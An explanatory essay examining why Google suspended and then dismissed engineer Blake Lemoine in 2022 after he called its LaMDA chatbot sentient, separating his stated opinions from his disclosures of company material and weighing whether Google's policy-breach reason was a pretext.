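# Why Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, and how the reason was misreported

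## What Lemoine claimed and the order of events

Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer, in July 2022, after he had called its chatbot LaMDA sentient and passed company information to people outside Google. Google said he had breached its employment and data security policies. The simple version of the story, that he was fired for calling LaMDA sentient, omits both the disclosures and Google's stated reason, and nobody has proved that his opinion cost him the job.

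On 6 June 2022 Google put Lemoine on paid administrative leave, a suspension while an employer investigates. The best-known events of the affair came on 11 June, when the Washington Post published a profile of Lemoine and he released a long transcript. Google did not dismiss him until 22 July.

### LaMDA and Lemoine's job

Google's research paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, as a family of language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The largest had 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and other web text. The model generated candidate replies and filtered them for safety. It could then check facts against outside tools, such as a search system or a calculator,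 before ranking the candidates. Google scored the results on how sensible, specific and interesting they were, and on safety, which included avoiding unfair bias.

In June 2022, LaMDA was available to Google staff but not to the public. Lemoine, who had joined Google in 2015 and was a senior software engineer in its Responsible AI organisation, had evaluated the system for bias as part of his job. He did not build LaMDA, but he told Futurism that he was a long-standing beta tester and had once helped the developers add a bias-reducing algorithm of his own. In 2021, Google was deciding whether the system was safe enough for products. The safety team lacked people who knew about bias, so Lemoine's manager offered him, and he spent one quarter on the evaluation alongside his other work. The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022), a reprint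 from the Guardian, dates his work on the system from autumn 2021.

He explained the method on a podcast, Mind Matters News' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023). He had LaMDA finish a story about a man applying for a loan at a bank, and kept that ending as a baseline. Then he changed a detail about the man, such as his age or ethnicity, and checked whether the ending changed too. He also told LaMDA to answer as a religious officiant in various places, to see whether its answers reflected the religions people practise there or the heavily Christian mix of the web. When he tried Israel, as a trick question with no neutral answer, LaMDA replied that it would serve "the one true religion, the Jedi Order". Lemoine thought it was joking to get out of a question "it wasn't comfortable with". He reported any problems he found to the developers, who could then retrain the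 model.

The question of whether LaMDA had feelings arose from conversations Lemoine held outside that assignment. Lemoine, who says he is also a Christian mystic priest, told NPR that he had gone back to the system "for my own personal edification", to see how it would handle religious topics. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said in the interview, published in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022).

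### What he meant by "sentient" and "person"

Lemoine used several words for what he thought he had found, and they do not mean the same thing.

Sentience ordinarily means the capacity to have feelings or experiences. On the Mind Matters podcast, Lemoine emphasized "sense making" more than sensing. He would not call a thermometer sentient, though it registers temperature. He thought a heating system that judged people's moods and picked a temperature to comfort them would be closer to sentience.

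When Lemoine called LaMDA a person, he meant that it had claims on others, not that it was human. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) quoted him telling Wired that "person and human are two very different things", since "human" is a biological term. He thought LaMDA was entitled to a lawyer. He also wanted Google's researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, a request that Business Insider's *A Google engineer claimed the company's AI chatbot was sentient* (2022) took from his Medium posts.

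Lemoine's claim that LaMDA had a soul was religious, and he was open about that. "Who am I to tell God where souls can be put?" he asked NPR. Someone can accept one of his claims and reject the others. Many people, for example, think a mouse feels pain but don't think it is a person or has a soul.

Lemoine told the Post that he had concluded LaMDA was a person "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist", a phrase repeated in Bloomberg's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022). He said that he had tried to run experiments to prove it and that senior executives had rebuffed him. His claim was therefore not a finding from his bias tests, though his job title made it easy to mistake it for one.

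Lemoine's statements about whether LaMDA was sentient varied in certainty. In the introduction to *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), the internal document that set out his case, he left the question open: "We can't answer that question definitively at this point." Yet in the conversation that follows, he told LaMDA that the purpose was to convince more engineers that it was a person. Shortly before his leave, he sent a message titled "LaMDA is sentient" to a 200-person Google mailing list on machine learning. When Robert Marks, the podcast's host, asked him in 2023 whether he believed LaMDA was sentient or only wanted people to look and decide, Lemoine said both.

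It is also unclear exactly what Lemoine was calling sentient. LaMDA talked to users through characters called personas, and Lemoine and his colleague asked in their document whether the question of sentience applied to each persona or to the system behind them. They had used a persona labelled "OG LaMDA" and noted that the chat page hid which model was running it. Lemoine later told Marks that the model was LaMDA 2, and that LaMDA amounted to "all of Google stitched together", with web indexing, YouTube and Maps behind a language model. The research paper describes only a model with a few tools attached. Lemoine may have meant a later internal version, or he may have been exaggerating.

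### The internal review

Lemoine and his colleague compiled the document from nine conversations with LaMDA, four that Lemoine held on 28 March 2022 and five that his colleague held two days later. They cut and reordered the exchanges to make one readable "interview" and marked where they had edited their own questions. They said they had left LaMDA's answers verbatim, apart from joining some together. The document was marked confidential, and Lemoine shared it with Google executives in April.

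Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the company's head of responsible innovation, rejected Lemoine's case. Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, took their names and Google's account of the review from the Post's story. A company spokesperson said that a team including ethicists and technologists had assessed Lemoine's concerns under Google's AI Principles, its rules for its AI work, and had told him that there was no evidence LaMDA was sentient "(and lots of evidence against it)". Google added that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that nobody else had come to his conclusion. This is good evidence that his view was unusual inside the company, but weaker evidence about whether LaMDA was sentient, since most of those people had presumably not set out to answer that question.

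Lemoine told NPR that during the review one vice president laughed at him and said souls were not something Google took seriously. In a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald carried, he said that human resources staff had repeatedly questioned his sanity, and that before the leave the company had suggested he take time off for his mental health. Lemoine is the only source for these details, and Google told Bloomberg that it does not comment on personnel matters. Both sides agree that the dispute was long. The Times described months of argument with managers, executives and human resources, and Google later said it had spent "many months" trying to correct him. His superiors therefore knew what he thought well before June.

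### Timeline

- 28 and 30 March 2022: Lemoine and a colleague hold the conversations with LaMDA that they later edit into an interview.
- April 2022: Lemoine shares the internal document "Is LaMDA Sentient?" with Google executives.
- After that, on a date the press reports do not give: Agüera y Arcas and Gennai look into the claim and reject it.
- Sunday 5 June: Lemoine, by his own account, hands documents to the office of a US senator, alleging religious discrimination at Google.
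- Monday 6 June: Google places him on paid administrative leave. Its human resources department tells him he has violated the confidentiality policy.
- 6 or 7 June: Lemoine announces the leave on Medium, in a post with the title "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work".
- Saturday 11 June: The Washington Post publishes its profile of Lemoine. He publishes the LaMDA transcript on Medium.
- Friday 22 July: Google dismisses him. Big Technology, a newsletter and podcast, has the news first.

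Of these dates, the dismissal's is the best documented. In *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022), Kantrowitz wrote that Lemoine told him the news while they were taping a podcast, only hours after it happened. Google confirmed it to Reuters the same day, according to Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022). Google has also confirmed the month of the leave, but the exact day comes from Lemoine. Lemoine is the only source for the visit to the senator's office and for its timing, the day before the leave. A CNN report on ABC7 dates his Medium post to 6 June and Business Insider dates it to 7 June, but the difference is unimportant.

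### The leave came first

Google suspended Lemoine five days before the Post ran its profile and before he put the transcript online. Many accounts wrongly say that Google suspended him after he published the conversations, or even because he did.

Google must have suspended Lemoine before the Post's story and the transcript were published. The New York Times credited the Post with first reporting the suspension, so it had already happened when the Post went to press. The transcript came out no earlier than the Post's story. Pasanek, who keeps a database of metaphors at the University of Virginia, took a line about LaMDA's "soul" from the transcript and dates its Medium page to 11 June. Some news reports got the order right at the time. Bloomberg wrote on 13 June that Lemoine had gone public after Google suspended him, and the BBC's *Blake Lemoine* (2022), on the dismissal, puts the leave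 before the transcript.

Google already had something to act on by 6 June. Lemoine had not yet addressed the general public when he was put on leave, but he had been talking to outsiders. He had talked to the senator's office, and he wrote in his Medium post that he had given Google a list of the people outside the company with whom he had discussed LaMDA, some of whom worked for the US government.

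### Why leave and dismissal must be kept apart

Google suspended Lemoine on 6 June, and the transcript went online on 11 June, so its publication could not have been a reason for the suspension unless Google expected it. It could have been a reason for his dismissal on 22 July. By then Lemoine had also talked about LaMDA to NPR, Wired and others, so Google had much more conduct to consider than when his leave began. His earlier contacts with outsiders could have influenced either decision.

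Google fired Lemoine after he published the transcript, and the transcript may have been part of the reason. The claim that Google suspended him for publishing it is false, because the suspension came first. When an account says only that Google "got rid of" Lemoine, readers can't tell which of his acts could have influenced each decision.

Lemoine had answered this before he was dismissed. In the Medium post announcing his leave, he argued that Google tends to suspend people "in anticipation of firing someone". By his account, the company has already made its decision and pays the employee for a few more weeks while its lawyers prepare. If that is what happened to him, Google had already decided by 6 June to dismiss him, and nothing he published afterwards can have been the reason.

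He may have been right, but he was describing what he believed the company usually did, at most a day after his leave began, and he offered no evidence that anyone had already decided his own case. The 46-day wait is equally consistent with Google completing the paperwork for a decision it had already made and with an open investigation during which Lemoine published a confidential document and gave interviews about it. Unless Google's internal records show that it had decided by 6 June to dismiss him, what he did in public that month remains one of the possible reasons for his dismissal.

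## The difference between stating an opinion and disclosing company material

An employee states an opinion when he tells someone what he believes, and discloses company material when he gives outsiders something the company has kept internal, such as a document, a record of a conversation or a look at an unreleased product. His reason for sharing the material does not change what he disclosed. Lemoine would have disclosed just as much if he had published the same transcript to show that LaMDA was a mindless text predictor. Telling a newspaper only that he thought machines could have souls would have disclosed nothing.

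Lemoine often stated his opinion and disclosed company material at the same time, because his evidence for the opinion belonged to Google. His acts can still be sorted by what he shared and with whom.

### What he said inside Google

The April document and the June message to the mailing list both went to Google staff. Lemoine and his colleague clearly wrote the document for people they worked with. Early in the interview, he told LaMDA they would share the conversation with other Google engineers, and perhaps with some non-engineers who worked with them. The closing pages gave an internal address for the chat tool, the hours at which the conversations should appear in Google's logs, and the username of an employee who could identify the model. A colleague would need those details to check the work, but including them meant the document contained internal company information as well as a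 record of a chat.

The document was marked "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know" across the top. That label rules out the idea that Lemoine thought the document was public, and he has never really suggested that he did. It doesn't prove that everything in the document was secret, since people put such labels on documents out of habit. When Robert Marks said on the Mind Matters News podcast that the document was originally for internal use, Lemoine answered "Yeah", and he agreed that releasing it had been his own decision.

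Sending the document to executives was the ordinary way to raise a concern, as Google later described it, rather than a disclosure. The only internal complaint in the Washington Post's profile, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), is about tone. A colleague on Lemoine's team had called the document's title "a bit provocative".

The message headed "LaMDA is sentient" is the clearest example of Lemoine stating an opinion. He sent it to the 200-person list before he lost access to his Google account on Monday 6 June, and closed by asking the recipients to look after LaMDA in his absence. Nobody replied. An employer might find such a message embarrassing or consider it a misuse of a work mailing list, but Lemoine didn't disclose Google's secrets to anyone outside the company by sending it. If Google had dismissed him for that email alone, it would be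 nearly accurate to say he was fired for claiming that LaMDA was sentient.

### What he took outside

Lemoine was consulting outsiders while he was still building his case. BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022) quotes a blog post in which he credited "outside consultation (including Meg Mitchell)" with helping him run experiments and gather enough evidence to take to senior staff. Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her in February 2021. According to The Daily Wire's *A Google Engineer Claimed That His AI Achieved Sentience*, his 6 June post also mentioned help from people in the US government.

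It is unclear how much he told these people. He could have asked an expert what would count as evidence of sentience without revealing anything about LaMDA, but anyone who helped with the experiments would probably have had to hear about the system. Tiku also reported that Mitchell had read a shortened version of the April document and had seen in it "a computer program, not a person", but did not say who gave it to Mitchell. If Lemoine gave it to her while he was seeking advice, part of a confidential document had left Google well before his leave. It is equally possible that Tiku showed it to Mitchell for comment.

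Tiku wrote that Lemoine had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and later accounts said that he had hired one for the chatbot. Lemoine disputed this in TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, an interview held shortly after his dismissal. He said that he had only invited an attorney to his house, and that the attorney talked with LaMDA and LaMDA retained him. He had already told Wired that he "was just the catalyst", according to Lodewick. He also told Wired that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the attorney began making filings for LaMDA, but Google denied this.

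Lemoine's correction is about whose client LaMDA was, and it doesn't help his defense on confidentiality. He says he let an outsider talk to an unreleased Google system in his home, presumably before 6 June, while his account still worked.

Lemoine had also spoken to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical activities at Google. According to a New York Times story reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Google sidelines engineer who claims its LaMDA AI is sentient*, the documents he says he gave a US senator's office concerned religious discrimination, not sentience. He could have handed over the same documents without believing LaMDA was sentient.

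Of Lemoine's disclosures, accounts of the affair most often leave out his demonstration of LaMDA to a reporter. In early June, Tiku wrote, Lemoine invited her over to talk to LaMDA. She asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that because she had never treated it like a person, it had acted like the robot she seemed to want. She then followed his advice on phrasing, and the conversation flowed. When she asked for bold ideas on climate change, LaMDA suggested taking public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and using reusable bags.

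Besides LaMDA's answers, the journalist saw a list of several LaMDA models on the screen. Lemoine told her that two of them, Cat and Dino, were being tested for talking to children. He also said that when he tried to make the system adopt a murderer's personality as part of his safety testing, he could get only the personality of an actor who played one on television. Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, denied that any part of LaMDA was being tested for communicating with children and said the models were internal research demos. Whoever was right, Lemoine had shown a journalist unreleased models and told her what he thought they were for. That is product information on any ordinary reading, whether or not LaMDA has feelings.

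The visit probably took place before Lemoine lost his account on 6 June, since he would have needed a working login. The date is not certain, because Tiku did not give the day and the Post was still dealing with him after his leave began. The BBC used a Washington Post portrait of him taken in San Francisco on 9 June. If the visit did come before 6 June, he had given the press access to LaMDA before Google suspended him, though there is no sign that Google knew at the time.

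The Post also received the written material. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* says the internal report was shared with the newspaper, separately from the transcript that Lemoine posted on Medium on 11 June. A reader could come across the interview with no sign of where it came from. When the art journal e-flux reprinted it on 15 June, Lemoine's text began with a short note on how he had edited it, instead of the confidentiality header and introduction addressed to Google that appeared in the internal document.

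The table lists the outside contacts and disclosures and shows whether each came early enough to be a reason for the leave, the dismissal or both.

| Date (2022) | Recipient | Source | Possible ground for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leave | Outside advisers, including Mitchell | BigDATAwire, The Daily Wire | Both, if he shared company information |
| Before the leave, by inference | A lawyer, who talked with LaMDA | Tiku, TechTarget | Both |
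| Before the leave | A House Judiciary Committee representative | Tiku | Both, if he shared company information |
| 5 June | A US senator's office | Deccan Herald | Both, but the leave only if Google knew within a day |
| Early June, probably by 6 June | A Washington Post reporter (demonstration) | Tiku | Dismissal; the leave only if Google already knew |
| By 11 June | The Washington Post (internal document) | Popular Science | Dismissal; the leave only if he sent it before 6 June and Google knew |
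| 11 June | The public (transcript on Medium) | The Daily Wire | Dismissal only |

Google could act only on what it knew, which by 6 June included at least the contacts on the list Lemoine had given it.

### What Google said in June and July

Google put Lemoine on leave for breaching its confidentiality policy, but the press did not quote Google giving that reason. Tiku gave it in her own words, and the Times story attributed it to the human resources department without quotation marks. Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022) and The Daily Wire both took it from Lemoine's Medium post. Gabriel's on-the-record remarks in June were instead about whether LaMDA was sentient, how cautiously Google was handling it, and Lemoine being a software engineer and not an ethicist.

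So the public learned the reason Google gave in June largely from Lemoine himself. That makes his account of what Google told him more believable, since he had little motive to invent an accusation of leaking against himself. In the same post, quoted by CNN, he also wrote that the leave was "in connection to an investigation of AI ethics concerns" he had been raising inside the company. The confidentiality breach and the unwelcome opinion were therefore competing explanations for the leave from the day it began.

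In July Google issued its own statement, which Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* printed in full. Google began with its AI Principles, said LaMDA had been through 11 distinct reviews, and called Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient "wholly unfounded". It then gave its reason for dismissing him, saying it was regrettable that "despite lengthy engagement on this topic" he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", which "include the need to safeguard product information".

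"Persistently" must mean more than one breach, or one that he kept up. "Include" allows for rules besides the one on product information, but Google did not name any. Nor did it mention the transcript, the reporter, the lawyer or Congress, or give the date of any violation. Google may have cited a single confidentiality policy in June but several policies in July because it had added his conduct after 6 June to the case, or because a press officer chose a broader phrase.

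Google had used similar language before. In November 2019 it dismissed four employees for "clear and repeated violations of our data security policies", according to a staff memo that Fortune (2019) published. The memo opened with a complaint that more information was being shared outside the company, including the names and details of employees. Passing internal information to outsiders therefore appears to be a central case of what Google calls a data security violation, and the term doesn't require a hacker or a stolen database. The memo can't show which of Lemoine's acts Google had in mind three years later.

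The wording of the July statement also made it easy to confuse the two matters. "This topic" refers to the sentience claim, so a single sentence covers both the argument about LaMDA and the breach of policy. A hurried reader could think that Lemoine's offence was persisting in his belief, when Google had accused him of persistently breaking its rules. Still, if Google wanted to keep his opinion out of the matter, it could have omitted "wholly unfounded" from its announcement.

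Several outlets nevertheless reported that Google had cited the transcript as its reason for suspending Lemoine. The Irish Times, running a Guardian article, wrote that Google said it had suspended him for publishing the conversations online. It did not quote Google, and the explanation could not have been true, because he published them after the suspension. Much of the article follows the Post's story, which contains no such explanation. Prater and Lodewick both credited the Post with reporting that the leave came after he published transcripts. Tiku had written in the Post only that it followed "aggressive moves", and her examples were his dealings with a lawyer and the House committee.

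After the dismissal, YugaTech wrote in a question-and-answer section that Google had fired him for violating employment policies after he shared a confidential transcript. The same page quotes Google's statement, which does not mention a transcript. *Google Fires Engineer Who Warned That Company's AI Reached Sentience* is closer to the statement, describing the offence as sharing internal information. Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic, after he claimed company’s AI system* reported that he was put on leave for talking about LaMDA with people outside Google. That fits the dates much better, although Google had not answered Fox's own questions.

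The transcript was probably among the July violations. Publishing it was Lemoine's most public use of Google's material, and he did so while already suspended over confidentiality. But this is an inference from the dates and the wording, and outlets that attributed it to Google had no quotation to support them.

### Lemoine's defence

Lemoine answered the charge in a tweet on the day he published. "Google might call this sharing proprietary property," he wrote, but he called it sharing a discussion he had had with a coworker. TechSpot's *Google has fired the AI engineer who said its chatbot is sentient* reproduces the tweet.

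In the tweet, Lemoine's defense of the disclosure depends on his opinion that LaMDA is a colleague, which would make the transcript a conversation between colleagues rather than a sample of a product's output. Even a reader who shares that opinion should not be persuaded. If he had questioned a human engineer about an unreleased system, written up the answers under a confidentiality header and posted them online, he would have disclosed the kind of conversation that employers' confidentiality rules largely exist to protect. The disclosure is also awkward given his own belief that LaMDA was entitled to give or refuse consent. In the interview, he asked it to agree to an audience of people at Google. He may have asked again before publishing, but the interview records no agreement to a worldwide audience.

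His better argument, as he put it to Tiku, was that people have a right to shape technology that may significantly affect their lives, and that "maybe us at Google shouldn't be the ones making all the choices". In the 6 June post, as The Daily Wire quotes it, he wrote that the public had a right to know how irresponsible the company was being. He made the case more fully to Marks, saying that companies develop their most advanced systems in secret and reveal them only once the publicity and the laws they want are in place. He argued that once companies begin to create intelligent entities, the decision is "no longer a private decision", and Google should not have a monopoly on it.

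This is a serious argument, and people who rejected his view of LaMDA accepted parts of it. Mitchell, who saw no person in the document, told Tiku that systems like this needed more transparency about their data. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research group, thought that large companies and labs should not be the only ones to control the future of language models. Lemoine could also say that he had first tried to raise the issue inside Google. He told TechTarget that he had asked the head of Google's Responsible Innovation team what evidence would convince her, and that she replied, "Nothing. Programs can't be sentient." He is the only source for this exchange, but if he reported it accurately, he had little to gain from writing another memo.

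There are objections to the argument that Lemoine's disclosures served the public. LaMDA was not a secret, since Google had presented it at its developer conference in 2021 and published a research paper in January 2022. The public could not talk to it, but an edited interview is a poor substitute for that. Nor did the interview let researchers trace the system's output back to the data that went in, which was the transparency Mitchell wanted. Gabriel said Google limited access because it was being careful about fairness and factual accuracy. The argument also suits the transcript better than Lemoine's decision to bring in a lawyer, which he did for LaMDA's benefit rather than the public's.

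All of this bears on whether Lemoine was justified in disclosing the material. A public interest in the material does not settle whether he broke Google's policy, because a rule against sharing product information can cover material that the public ought to see. Lemoine seems to have understood this. He told TechTarget that the public's knowledge of what happens inside these companies depends entirely on engineers who put their careers at risk by "going rogue". In saying so, he defended breaking the rules and came close to admitting that he had broken them.

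## Whether the reason Google gave was the real reason

Even if every one of Lemoine's disclosures broke Google's policies, that doesn't show that Google fired him because of them. An employer can find that an employee broke the rules and still fire him for another reason.

### Two arguments and what each leaves out

Set out step by step, the simple version goes like this:

1. Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient.
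2. Google rejected the claim.
3. Google then fired him.
4. Therefore, Google fired him for the claim.

The premises are true, but the conclusion follows only if Lemoine's claim led Google to act. The order of events doesn't show that it did, because by July he had also shown LaMDA to a reporter and published the transcript.

People who correct the simple version usually argue as follows:

1. Google said it dismissed Lemoine for breaching its policies.
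2. Lemoine did pass company material to outsiders.
3. Therefore, Google fired him for disclosure.

SFist (2022) made a version of this argument about the leave two days after the Post's profile. It said Google had probably suspended Lemoine over the documents he gave a senator's office, adding that "people get canned for that". The correction is a better argument than the simple version, since a stated reason that matches real conduct is some evidence of motive. But it still depends on the premise that Google acted on the reason it stated. Employers choose which reasons to publish, and a widely broken rule gives them a convenient reason to dismiss someone they already want to remove.

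### Pretext, mixed motives and but-for causes

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. If Google's managers had wanted Lemoine gone since April because his belief about LaMDA embarrassed them, and then used his disclosures as an excuse, the stated reason would be a pretext even though the breaches were real. If the managers were both alarmed by the leaks and tired of arguing about whether LaMDA had a soul, Google had mixed motives.

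A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. The disclosures were a but-for cause of Lemoine's dismissal if Google would have kept him had he made none. An outcome can have more than one but-for cause. Perhaps Google would have tolerated his belief alone and forgiven a leak about something less interesting, in which case the belief and the disclosures were both but-for causes.

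Lemoine would have had no reason to publish the transcript if he had never come to think LaMDA was sentient, so his belief was a but-for cause of his dismissal. But a driver who speeds because he is late for a wedding still gets the ticket for speeding. Anyone who claims that Google fired Lemoine for his belief has to show that the belief itself influenced Google's decision.

### Timing

Google knew about Lemoine's belief long before it acted. He told executives as senior as Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, that LaMDA was a child of seven or eight, according to the New York Times story in Deccan Herald. None of the press accounts mentions formal discipline during those months. Google put him on leave only after he had taken his concerns to outsiders, which suggests that the belief alone had not been enough to prompt the leave.

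Google may already have been losing patience with Lemoine, even without formally disciplining him, if human resources did ask him whether he had seen a psychiatrist, as he says. The "LaMDA is sentient" email came just before his leave but is unlikely to have caused it. Lemoine mentioned his coming absence in the email, so he apparently knew or expected that he was about to go.

The dates are also consistent with retaliation for Lemoine's complaint of religious discrimination. AI and Faith dates a post by him about it to 2 June, four days before the leave, and his documents for the senator's office were on the same subject. Church Times places his public denunciation of Google after the leave, but gives no date. Google would have acted at about the same time whether it was punishing him for that complaint or enforcing confidentiality. The timing is therefore evidence against the sentience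 claim as the sole trigger, but it doesn't show whether Google was responding to the leaks or to the discrimination complaint.

### The vice president who wrote about consciousness

On 9 June 2022, three days after Lemoine's leave began, The Economist published *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022), an essay by one of the two people who had rejected Lemoine's case. It included what Agüera y Arcas called an unedited chat with LaMDA about three children in a playground. In the scene he described, Lucy glances at Ramesh and gives Mateo a dandelion, which Mateo squashes. Asked about Lucy, LaMDA replied that she might feel slighted. It also suggested that Ramesh might be pleased that Lucy was learning Mateo was not always a good playmate.

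Agüera y Arcas argued from exchanges like this that a system must learn to model people to predict what they will say. He linked this to a view that consciousness is simply what it is like to model oneself and others. He wrote of talking to such systems, "I felt the ground shift under my feet."

Anyone who suspects a pretext can fairly point out that two Google employees discussed LaMDA and consciousness in public that week and published its replies, but only Lemoine lost his job. There is no report that Google disciplined the other employee.

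Lemoine's and Agüera y Arcas's cases differed in three ways, the first being what they claimed. Agüera y Arcas's Economist essay is about progress towards consciousness. Unlike Lemoine, he did not call LaMDA a person or ask anyone to obtain its consent, and he warned of its "absurd blunders". In June, Google's spokesperson similarly distinguished considering sentient AI as a long-term possibility from attributing sentience to current chatbots. But the two men's views were closer than this suggests. In another essay, for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Agüera y Arcas wrote that there is no objective answer to when an "it" becomes a "who", and that for many people neural networks would probably become a "who" very soon.

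He also outranked Lemoine. He was a vice president who led an AI team, so speaking for Google's research was closer to his job than to Lemoine's, and he would have found it easier to get permission. He wrote a signed essay for The Economist's section of invited articles, presumably with Google's approval, although neither he nor the company seems to have said so. Lemoine, by contrast, posted a document marked confidential while he was suspended over confidentiality.

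The comparison shows that Google had no general ban on discussing machine consciousness, or even on publishing LaMDA's words, but not how Google would have treated an engineer who called LaMDA a person and leaked nothing. The colleague who helped Lemoine with the interview might be a better comparison. There is no report that Google punished this colleague, but the press did not name them, so a quiet reprimand could easily have gone unnoticed. The colleague also may not have shared Lemoine's conclusion, since Google said it knew of nobody else who did.

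### What Google might have done in other circumstances

The months of internal argument suggest that Lemoine could have kept his job, at least for a while, if he had gone on saying that LaMDA was sentient but had disclosed nothing. In its July statement, printed by Engadget, Google called those discussions "part of the open culture that helps us innovate responsibly", though a company would say that whether or not it was true.

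Google had fired people before after disputes over their views. In 2017 it fired the engineer James Damore after his memo became public and caused a media controversy over gender stereotypes, as Fortune (2017) reported. In March 2022 it fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, who says he was fired for challenging a Google paper on using AI to design computer chips, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). So Lemoine might still have lost his job if he had given several interviews about LaMDA's soul without revealing anything confidential. What he said to his managers in private seems to have put his job at much less risk.

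An internal Google document obtained by Vice gives some idea of how the company usually treated employees who leaked material about subjects other than sentience. In 2020, 86 percent of security allegations against employees included mishandling confidential information, for example by passing internal material to outsiders. A person who provided the document said that Google had dismissed 26 people over security incidents in 2019 and 18 in 2018. Vice noted that Google could also respond with a warning, training or coaching. Dismissal was therefore an established penalty for leaking but not an automatic one, though the figures don't show what share of leakers lost their jobs.

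Lemoine published a confidential document while he was suspended, and it is hard to imagine Google keeping an engineer who did that, whatever the document said. The publication is good evidence that his disclosures would have been enough to get him dismissed in July. It is weaker evidence about the leave in June, because Google has not said which contacts it was acting on then, and a warning might have been enough for some of them.

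### Why people doubted Google

Google had an obvious interest in giving the reason it did, since saying it had fired an engineer for raising an ethical concern would have been damaging, while a breach of data security sounds routine. Google never listed the breaches, so nobody outside the company could check them against the dates.

In his 6 June post, Lemoine wrote that Google was preparing to fire "yet another AI Ethicist for being too concerned about ethics", as quoted by Ars Technica. Bloomberg noted that he compared himself with Margaret Mitchell and others from Google's AI ethics group. Mitchell and her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had left after a dispute over a paper they co-wrote on the risks of large language models.

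Gebru and Google disagree even about whether she resigned. In an email to colleagues, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she wrote that a senior manager had called her to a meeting at short notice and told her to retract the paper. At first nobody would tell her what was wrong with it, but later her manager was allowed to read her the feedback from a confidential document, without saying who had written it. She told Megan Kacholia, a vice president, that she would leave after a transition period if Google did not address her concerns. According to Fortune (2020), Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and cited the email to colleagues as behaviour "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

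Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave the company's side in an email that Platformer also published. He said the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that it ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met demands that included naming everyone consulted in the review, and Google accepted her decision.

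Mitchell's case is closer to Lemoine's, because Google accused her of taking documents. Google told Axios that she had repeatedly violated its code of conduct and security policies, including by "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's allegations of discrimination. Mitchell had publicly criticised Google over Gebru's departure. Her own announcement read only "I'm fired." Google said it had followed the recommendations of investigators and a review committee, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. A person familiar with the matter said that her team got little explanation.

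The four engineers whom Google fired over data security in November 2019 also disputed the reason. They said Google had fired them for organising against its work with US Customs and Border Protection (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019, *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint*). A regional director of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, partly supported them, alleging that Google had retaliated against one of the four, Laurence Berland, for looking at documents and calendars that were open to staff (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*). Google denied wrongdoing. It settled with Berland in 2021 and with six other engineers in March 2022, four months before it dismissed Lemoine (O'Brien, 2022, *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*).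 The settlements ended the case before anyone had ruled on whether Google's stated reason was a pretext.

This history made Lemoine's suspicion reasonable, but it is limited evidence about his own case. Mitchell and the 2019 engineers had all criticised Google, and Google had accused them of misusing information, so their cases are as ambiguous as his. None of the others was in trouble for thinking a chatbot was conscious, and Gebru and Mitchell had warned that people would wrongly see minds in language models. If there was a pattern, it was that Google looked for grounds to remove employees who caused it trouble, and Lemoine caused far more trouble by going public than by believing LaMDA was conscious.

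### Religious discrimination and the law

Lemoine also accused Google of discriminating against him because of his religion. He said that his opinions about LaMDA rested on his religious beliefs and that human resources had treated those beliefs as a sign of illness. In a post on 11 June, quoted by AI and Faith, he wrote that his boss would never believe that a computer program could be a person, and added, "That's not science. That's faith." Google's dismissal statement did not address the allegation. If he was right about his treatment, the simple version may be partly true, because hostility to his belief would have been one of Google's motives.

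Most private employment in the United States, including in California, is "at will", which means an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless the law forbids it. Google therefore did not need a policy breach to fire Lemoine, and dismissing an engineer for a purely technical opinion about a chatbot would generally have been legal. Giving a false reason for a dismissal matters in court mainly when the real reason is illegal.

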